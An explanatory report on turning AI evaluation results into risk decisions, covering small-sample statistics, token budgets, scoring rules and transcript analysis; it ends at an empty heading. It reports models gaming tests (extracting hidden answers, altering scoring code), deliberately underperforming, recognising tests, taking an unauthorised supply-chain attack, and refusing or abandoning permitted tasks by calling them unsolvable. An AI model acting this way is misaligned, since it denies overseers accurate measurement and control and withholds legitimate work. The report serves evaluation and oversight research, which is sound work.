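# Interpreting AI evaluation results for risk decisions: what institutions need and what they have

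## From a test result to a decision

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, a tester gives the model an input and applies a grading rule to its output (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). Many evaluations serve product development, such as testing whether a company's new model writes better code than the old one. A smaller group concerns serious harm. Developers and governments use these tests to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, or could carry out long chains of actions with little human control. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, reports that many leading AI companies have committed to running them regularly (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025).

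The tests produce scores and long records of what the model did. People then have to judge what these results imply about the chance of serious harm, and decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Neither task has a settled method. McCaslin and colleagues found little consensus on how to interpret evaluation evidence or use it in decisions. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, calls converting raw results into meaningful capability levels a significant challenge. According to CSET's explainer *AI Safety Evaluations*, many policymakers are still unclear about how the tests work.

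### One result, five steps

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to release it in three weeks. Its testers have built ten simulated company networks. In each, the model starts with control of one employee's computer and has to reach a file on a protected server. (The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, extensively uses a similar format, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target system.) The model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. This harness provides a command line, a network scanner and a file for notes. The model gets one attempt at each network and completes 4 of the 10.

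Getting from that score to a decision takes five steps. Someone must determine whether the score is sound, what the transcripts show, which threat model the result bears on, whether the result changes the risk assessment, and who may act on it.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely. If the ten networks were a random sample of similar networks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to about 74%. The score also doesn't show whether the model can reliably break into four of the networks and never into the other six, or whether it has something like a 40% chance against any of them. The difference matters to an attacker who can try again. Five tries gain nothing against a network the model can never break into, but if each try has an independent 40% chance, the probability of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or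 92%. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget. Better tools might have raised the score from 4 to 7. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

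The testers next read the transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one test run: the model's messages, its visible reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the test environment when the run ends. For example, a booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a final check can also find the flight correctly booked even though the agent made a huge mistake in an earlier step.

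In the invented case, the readers find that one of the four successes is invalid because the model found a password that an earlier run had left behind. (Anthropic observed something similar in some of its internal tests, where its model Claude gained an unfair advantage from the change history of previous trials.) Two of the six failures also turn out to be invalid, because the harness crashed. That leaves three successes in seven valid runs, or 43%. This is close to the original 40%, but with fewer runs the interval around it is even wider. The readers also learn two things that no count could have shown them: all three valid successes relied on publicly known flaws in software that the imaginary owners had failed to update, and none of the ten networks had anyone defending it.

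A threat model is a stated path from a model's capability to a harm: who acts, by what steps, and against what obstacles. The AI Security Institute says that nobody can translate evaluation results into risk assessments without detailed threat modelling. How much the same score matters depends on the threat model. In one, a criminal gang extorts small firms, many of which run out-of-date software and have no security staff. The gang can get into a network with stolen passwords it has bought, and it knows how to collect a ransom, but it has too few people who can move through the network once inside. The test result bears directly on that shortage. In another, a hostile state wants to shut down a power grid whose operators watch their systems around the clock. The result is of little use for assessing this threat, because the state already employs people who can do what the model did, and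 the test included no defenders.

In both cases, the relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete the task with the model than without it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder: each actor starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise or materials, and the model may supply some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore pose very different risks when used by a novice and by a well-equipped organisation.

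Threat modelling comes third here only because the example began with a finished score. A careful evaluator does much of it before building the test, since the threat model determines what to simulate. If the testers had started from the threat to the power grid, they would have put defenders in the test networks.

The fourth step is to ask whether the result changes what the developer, or anybody else, believed about the risk. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said it requires further safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suppose the framework in the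 invented case sets a threshold at breaking into a typical small company's network without expert help. Three successes against neglected, undefended networks hardly prove that the model has crossed it, but they may well be enough to make a rule-out unjustified. A rule-out is the judgement that the evidence is strong enough to say a model has *not* reached the threshold.

How much the assessment should change depends on what it relied on before. If the developer had argued that its models were safe because none could get through even one such network, a single clean success refutes the argument. The same success changes little if the developer had already assumed that its models could do this and relied on detecting and banning criminal users. The assessment should then focus on whether the detection works.

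Developers may be tempted to look at the score before deciding what result would have been worrying. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want them to state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion, and whether they registered that interpretation in advance. In a sample text they wrote, a fictional developer moves its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model raises novices' performance by 30 percentage points or more. The AI Security Institute describes a similar goal for its own thresholds. Under both proposals, somebody still has to use judgement to choose the conditions, but readers can see if the developer later changes its mind.

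Developers set out their conclusions in two kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. In the invented case, the developer would give the 4 of 10 result in the system card, preferably with an explanation of the three spoiled runs, and argue in the risk report what the result means for the gang and the small firms.

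The last question is who may act. The developer can postpone the release, limit it to vetted customers, add safeguards or go ahead. An outside evaluator can usually only advise, or publish if its agreement with the developer allows it. A government institute can warn ministers, and a regulator may be able to order changes, though legal powers differ considerably between jurisdictions. All of them have limited time. The AI Security Institute expects its lightest, automated round of tests to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its most thorough round to take several weeks. The developer in the example has three weeks in all. McCaslin and colleagues write that in some past releases the people interpreting the results had only hours or days before deployment.

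### Running a test and interpreting one

All five steps come after running the test, which has become fairly easy. The cyber agency of a small country, for example, could download Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI created, along with ten publicly available intrusion tasks. It could buy ordinary customer access to a model and have its own score of 4 out of 10 by evening. But it could not tell a minister whether the six failures are reassuring, because nobody on the staff would know whether the model had no other approaches to try or the harness cut off its commands, and nobody would have worked out which attackers the ten tasks resemble.

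Even experienced organisations can take time to discover that a test score is misleading. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found several faults in the test. The grader rejected the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. An institution that could run the test but not investigate it would have reported 42% in good faith. If a test of a dangerous capability understated a model's score by that much, the model could be approved with safeguards meant for a much weaker one.

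Conversely, a biologist who has never run an evaluation may be very good at judging which laboratory step would still defeat a novice with a chatbot, but depends on what the tester wrote down. McCaslin and colleagues observe that a reader can learn little about real-world danger from a benchmark score alone, such as 60%. In their standard, they ask testers to report the details a reader would need to find out more, such as the number of test items, how the tester scored them, which safeguards were switched on, and how human experts did on the same questions. They found that many published reports leave out details of this kind.

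### What institutional capacity consists of

To take a result through all five steps, an institution needs expertise, access to evidence, independence from the developer, and authority to act. Four more hypothetical institutions, each faced with the same model, illustrate how an institution can have three of these and still fail because it lacks the fourth.

A consumer-protection regulator has inspectors, legal powers and no ties to the industry, but it employs almost no one who has worked with AI models. The developer hands over everything, including ten transcripts of several hundred pages each. The regulator's lawyers read the summary, see that the model failed more often than it succeeded, and close the file. The regulator lacks expertise, and more documents would not have helped. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), highly technical output with little context can make it harder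 for decision-makers to know what to do. The policy specialists interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* (2026) all spoke of the need for clear takeaways, because people in policy have limited time to piece technical results together. That is reasonable, but a shorter summary only partly solves the problem, because its writer interprets the results on the regulator's behalf.

The next example is a publicly funded licensing board of experienced security researchers that can block a sale. It may test only the version of the model that customers will get. That version refuses to attack anything, so the board records 0 out of 10. The board cannot establish whether the model is unable to break into the networks or just unwilling, and a criminal who gets round the refusals could use any ability the model has. The board lacks access to the evidence that would settle this. The AI Security Institute asks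 developers for a version without the trained refusals to get such evidence. The US government's testing centre frequently receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

The third body is the developer's own risk team. Its members built the networks, can see every internal record and have the authority to stop a release. McCaslin and colleagues grant that developers are often in the best position to interpret their own results, since they know both the system and the test. But this team lacks independence, because its head reports to the executive who promised investors a launch date. The team has to judge whether to count the crashed runs and how typical an undefended network is. Without falsifying anything, it settles each of these judgment calls in the way that keeps the launch on schedule.

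Finally, a non-profit places two independent experts inside the company. They read the same transcripts as the risk team and conclude that the company can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The company disagrees and releases the model on schedule, which the non-profit has no authority to prevent.

In some industries, one public body combines most of these parts. The Associated Press draws the comparison with cars. The US road-safety agency crashes the vehicles itself, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards, but no single body does all this for AI.

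### The actors

Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train the models, run their own evaluations, and write the safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports.

UK AISI is a research organisation within the British government that tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers about the models' capabilities and risks.

CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026, is the testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

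The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Some of its staff also work on evaluation methods and wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) with researchers from METR, RAND and elsewhere.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this work, but developers supply the model access and computing credits it uses.

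Other independent evaluators are specialists, such as Irregular in security and SecureBio in biological risk. The Associated Press reports that the large AI companies can limit such evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

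## What a score establishes and what it leaves open

In the invented case, the model got into 4 of 10 networks with one harness, one attempt per network and one grading rule. The testers chose these conditions, and under others the same model might have scored 1 or 9. Before using a score, a reader needs to know the task set, the number of attempts, the harness, the elicitation, the computing budget, the scoring rule, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

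### How the testers' choices move the result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of cyber test. Its narrow suite consists of self-contained puzzles, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must work through in many linked steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles but took over a whole simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts. Each figure alone would give a very different impression of the model. Scores also vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, and AISI warns that a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much a model could help in the others.

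"Attempts" can mean fresh runs or repeated answers within the same run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models keep submitting answers to the same problem. Compared with the first submission, this raised success by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9.3 points when the models got no feedback on whether they were right, and 25.2 points when they got it from the test software. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the threat. A hacker finds out immediately whether a stolen password works, but a novice following a model's laboratory advice may not find out for weeks whether it worked.

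The harness limits how long a model can usefully work. Every model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, and a long run soon exceeds that amount. Some harnesses then replace the older text with a summary written by the model, so the run can continue. Harnesses also differ in how much they cost to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent set-ups. If the testers set a spending limit, an expensive harness will reach it much sooner.

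Elicitation can also include adjusting the model's settings or training it further on similar tasks. But if testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the result overstates what the model can do on new ones. The AI Security Institute keeps separate sets of tasks for refining prompts and for scoring.

Finally, the same model can score very differently with its safeguards on and off. In December 2026, UK AISI published results for two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the results do not reflect what the models would do in public use, because the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards.

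### How much the computing budget matters

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use on each task, which keeps tests affordable and makes their results comparable. *More compute, more capability*, a UK AISI briefing from the summer of 2026, examined how these caps affect scores.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, tasks from five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The researchers added earlier results from 71 of the institute's cyber puzzles, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and from one cyber range, with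 a cap of 100 million.

They then drew a curve for each model instead of reporting a single score. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the height of the curve at t tokens is the share of runs that have produced a correct answer by that point:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i ever succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and κᵢ is the number of tokens run i had used when it first succeeded. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if that first success came within t tokens and 0 otherwise. An ordinary test score is one point on this curve, at whatever budget the testers chose.

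The token budget had a large effect on results in cyber tests. About 8% of the institute's puzzles were solved only when models could use 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. The budget also changed the estimated time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. At an 80% chance of success, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so an institution that tested only with small budgets would also underestimate the speed of progress.

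AISI attributes this to task length. The number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a human needs, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times longer therefore takes a model roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for serious harm.

The briefing warns policymakers that scores from small budgets can lead them to underestimate models' capabilities and risks. This could distort decisions about whether to release a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). UK AISI's earlier study with Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which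 could take it across a capability threshold. In that study, the average run with a cap of 50 million tokens cost the institute around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so the price may not deter many attackers.

The warning does not apply equally to every test. The briefing reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that published evaluations on these benchmarks sometimes already allow 7 or 16 million tokens, and that exceeding those budgets added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points. Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rose about 12 points when models exceeded the usual budgets, though the gains differed widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench,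 a medical benchmark. A reader who knows only that a test used a "standard" budget can't tell how much a larger one would raise the score.

### One model and three time horizons

Scoring rules can matter even more than budgets. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure is how long humans would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

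The difficulty was that the model cheated, and did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

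| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each of these figures is flawed. The first counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have completed it honestly, so the figure may be too low. The third counts cheating as weeks of skilled work, when the model may only have found the answer key, and it is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks to give reliable measurements. Excluding the cheating attempts seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The interval around 71 hours therefore extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

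METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The interval around the first, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither 71 nor 270. It accounts for chance variation when cheating is counted as failure, but not for uncertainty about whether cheating should be counted that way.

A regulator that received only the 11.3-hour figure would have ranked the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* does. It would probably have seen no reason for new precautions. If it had received only the 71-hour figure, which is nearly two working weeks, it might have asked for further tests before release. If it had received only the 270-hour figure, it could have concluded that the model could carry out substantial research projects on its own, and tried to stop the release.

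METR's own conclusion was closest to the first. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly ahead of other leading models or could fully automate AI research. But it based this on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The regulator who had the 11.3-hour figure would have reached a similar view from a number that could not support it. The regulator would also have missed the cheating, which could matter a great deal to anyone planning to give the model access to important systems.

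### What ten attempts can show

Even when everyone agrees on the scoring, a small number of attempts leaves a model's success rate uncertain. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to complete takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

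Three successes in ten give an observed rate of 30%, but the 95% exact interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The interval excludes true rates that would make a result this high or this low very unlikely. At a true rate of 6.7%, a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and at 65.2% it would have the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer. The result is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds once in fifteen tries and with one that succeeds in nearly two out of three.

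For 6 completions in 10 attempts, the interval is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the other checkpoint's interval. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 37% of such comparisons. The results on this range therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. A second range, Cooling Tower, strengthens the case, because the older checkpoint could not complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

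A score of 0 out of 10 does not rule out a high success rate. A model with a true success rate of p fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 2.5% until p reaches about 31%. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out success rates of 5% or more by the same 2.5% threshold, testers would need 72 attempts with no successes.

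Attempts on realistic networks are expensive, however. On Zero Energy, a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Estimating a success rate of around 30% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 runs, which at that price would cost about $34,000 for one model on one network. UK AISI has described a more efficient method, in which testers continue where the results are still uncertain and stop once they reach a chosen level of precision, rather than fixing the number of runs in advance.

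More runs would narrow the interval, but they would not show how the model performs elsewhere. All ten attempts at The Last Ones targeted the same network, so the interval applies only to that network, with that harness and that budget. This is a sample of one company network, and an atypical one, since it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI does account for variation between tasks as well as between runs when it estimates time horizons, but only six of the tasks in its narrow suite take humans eight hours or more.

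The Zero Energy results show that a confidence interval can look very good even when the test was set up incorrectly. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The lower bounds of the exact intervals are 74% and 72%. But an error in the set-up let both models reach internal systems that they should first have had to break into. Every run had this same advantage, so the results were consistent and the statistics could not have revealed the error. An unrelated technical fault also cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving it out seems reasonable, but counting it as a failure would reduce that model's lower bound from 72% to 62%.

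### Why a failure proves less than a success

An estimate is meant to be close to the true value and can miss it in either direction. A lower bound means only that the true value is at least that high. AISI argues for reading a model's score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the model's budget runs out. It also called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

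One genuine success establishes that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also mean that the budget was too small, the prompt was poor, the harness broke, the model refused, or the model recognised the test and held back. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of UK AISI's six longest puzzles every time. When the institute removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure therefore showed little about how it would have handled the industrial part.

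Successes also have limits as evidence. They must be genuine, and the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows that this can't be assumed. Even genuine successes carry over only to similar conditions. AISI concluded from the first results on The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but that it was uncertain whether it could attack well-defended ones. The observed success rate is also not necessarily a lower bound on the true rate. Six successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the range, but its true success rate in the same set-up could still be 30%.

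A failure can sometimes justify a rule-out. It becomes stronger evidence of inability as testers eliminate the other explanations for it, and they can check directly whether the token budget was too small. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. A model that rises from 60% to 62% over that last doubling gains 2 ÷ log₁₀2, or about 6.6 percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as weak growth. All ten models they examined were still improving on the cyber puzzles at 50 million tokens by this measure, so their remaining failures there are poor evidence of inability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

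McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that even a flat curve could start rising again with better tools or a different harness. How far testers need to go depends on which attackers they are worried about. Results at small budgets are informative about attackers with little money, but ruling out risk from a hostile state requires testing with the largest budgets and the most determined elicitation.

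### What a test report should state

The details that McCaslin and colleagues ask for in their reporting standard, which covers chemical and biological tests, are a starting point. For tests in which a model acts over many steps, AISI and Irregular also want to see the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which they say some organisations report but not yet consistently. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing different generations of models only at matching budgets. Combining these proposals with the problems above gives the following minimum:

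- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on;
- the number and type of tasks, and how they differ from real conditions;
- the number of runs per task, the number of answers allowed per run, and any feedback the model received;
- the harness and the elicitation methods, including whether the testers tuned them on separate tasks;
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and whether the score was still rising when the model reached them;
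- the scoring rule, with the results under other reasonable rules if they differ much;
- the number of successes and valid runs, a confidence interval, and the reasons for excluding any runs;
- the performance of humans or earlier models on the same tasks.

Most of this can be reported in a few sentences. An entry for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, using the figures in Help Net Security and Mathur, could read: "With its safeguards disabled, the model obtained the administrator's password hash on one simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs (exact 95% confidence interval: 74% to 100%). The median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a router error let the models reach internal services from the start." Describing the harness, token limit and elicitation methods would take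 another two or three lines.

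## What transcripts show that scores hide

Even a complete test report mainly shows how often a model succeeded. Somebody has to read the transcripts to find out how it succeeded or why it failed. UK AISI usually reports its tests of AI agents as average pass rates, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* cautions that a pass rate on its own can hide important nuances. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, add that a pass rate doesn't show whether more engineering effort would let the model solve more tasks.

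### What readers look for

Models fail some tasks because the tasks themselves are faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 models' results on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers and must follow a written policy. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially those on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Language models then compared the transcripts with the official answers, and the researchers checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

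On average, the models solved 20.8% of all the tasks in five out of five attempts, but 40.0% of the 25 sound ones. These figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks. The original score was therefore only about half the models' reliability on sound tasks.

Other failures are refusals. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 40 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and got unexpectedly low scores. The transcripts showed that in several cases the agent had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The scoring software counted these runs as failures, so the testers would have to rerun the affected puzzles before using the score in a rule-out.

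Cheating, by contrast, usually inflates scores. In cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs, took the solution to a programming task from the project's later history, and altered the scoring code so that it reported a success. The three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat such runs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, which appeared before the US centre became CAISSI, mentions AI tools that the centre's staff built to find and fix cheating in their own tests. Attempts to cheat don't always invalidate a score, though. If nearly all of them occurred in runs that failed anyway, they did little to inflate it.

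A run that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. Claude Mythos Preview's pass rate on The Last Ones, for example, doesn't show that the model completed about two thirds of the steps on average. Scores also hide failed attempts to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues mention a run in which OpenAI's o3 looked for a solution that had leaked into a task's metadata and didn't find it. The run's score is the same as for an ordinary failure, but a slightly more skilful model might have cheated successfully.

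Evaluation awareness is harder to detect. In AgentHarm, a test of how harmful agents can be, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later. A model may refuse a harmful request in such a test because it recognised the test, and it might still help a real criminal. Models can also underperform on purpose. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 wrote that too good a result in physics would bring a penalty, and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score did not reflect that it had considered doing so.

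Dubois and colleagues provide a sample program that searches transcripts for evaluation awareness and records which details made the model suspicious, but they list the best way to detect such awareness as an open question. Searching for the word "test" also finds every routine code check, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Even if the model clearly writes that it is being tested, that doesn't prove it behaved differently as a result. To establish that, testers would have to remove the details that revealed the test, run the task again and compare the results.

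Transcripts can also contain harmful actions that nobody asked for. Some customer service agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation of a more serious incident, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on). Models with the same score may also differ greatly in how easily users can talk them into breaking rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on τ-Bench Airline, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give persistent customers a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy forbade.

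### From reading to counting

A single transcript can prove that a behaviour occurs, but readers have to count how many transcripts show it to judge whether it is common enough to change a conclusion. Dubois and colleagues, from UK AISI, the US centre, METR and several other research organisations, set out a procedure for doing this.

The readers first choose a question and a sample. A targeted sample is good for discovering problems, and might include suspiciously quick successes, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. To estimate how common a problem is, they need a random sample, and a large one if the problem is rare. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n transcripts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires 299 transcripts for a behaviour in 1% of runs, and 2,995 for one in 0.1% of runs. These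 figures assume that the reader never overlooks the behaviour, and a reader who notices only 80% of cases would need 373 transcripts instead of 299. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of models' reasoning, so few institutions could read this many transcripts by hand.

The next step is to write a coding guide, or rubric, that defines what counts as the behaviour. For the Cybench runs, Dubois and colleagues used four categories: the agent tries earnestly, refuses in part but makes meaningful progress, avoids the task without openly refusing, or refuses throughout. They had to revise the guide when they found that some models abandoned puzzles by claiming the puzzles were unsolvable, which they decided to count as avoidance. That rule may work for Cybench, but in a test with many broken tasks it would classify honest reports that a task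 can't be solved as avoidance.

People then apply the guide to some of the transcripts, ideally without knowing what result the researchers expect. One careful reader can be enough for objective features, such as whether a command worked. For judgements such as whether an action was harmful, several readers should code the same transcripts, and the researchers should measure how well they agree. The percentage of agreement can be misleading if the behaviour is rare. Suppose two readers each label 5 of 100 transcripts as cheating, but only 2 of these are the same. They disagree on 6 transcripts and agree on 94, but nearly all of their agreement concerns transcripts in which neither saw anything. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the measures that Dubois and colleagues suggest, corrects for agreement by chance:

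α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement, 6%, and Dₑ is the rate we would expect if the readers had assigned the same labels at random, about 9.5%. Alpha is then about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Readers who agree this poorly need a clearer guide before they code any more transcripts.

Once people can apply the guide consistently, a language model can apply it to the remaining transcripts. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes Inspect Scout, free software for searching transcripts and building automated readers called scanners. Kirgis and colleagues found the faulty airline tasks using Docent, a similar tool made by the research group Transluce. AISI also offers Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

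Scanners sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, miss things in the middle of long texts, or report content that isn't there. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend making the scanner cite the passage that supports each label. They also advise retesting the scanner whenever its underlying language model changes.

The last step is to check the scanner's labels by hand. People need to include transcripts in which it found nothing, to learn what it missed. In a check on 400 samples, the refusal scanner assigned the right one of four categories in 99.0% of cases. However, refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and a scanner for deception might do much worse. The team also revised its coding guide after seeing the results and then compared the scanner with the same human labels again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that were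 not used to refine the guide.

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that it detects 90% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of all other transcripts. It reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain the behaviour:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 true cases | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 other transcripts | about 100 | about 9,890 |

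The scanner flags about 109 transcripts, and only 9, or 8%, are real cases. An institution that published the raw count would make the behaviour look eleven times as common as it is. The scanner is still very useful as a filter, because people have to read 109 transcripts instead of 10,000. They would miss one case, which might be the most serious. The scanner's overall accuracy of 99% doesn't show any of this, since a scanner that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

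### The Hugging Face incident as a test of scale

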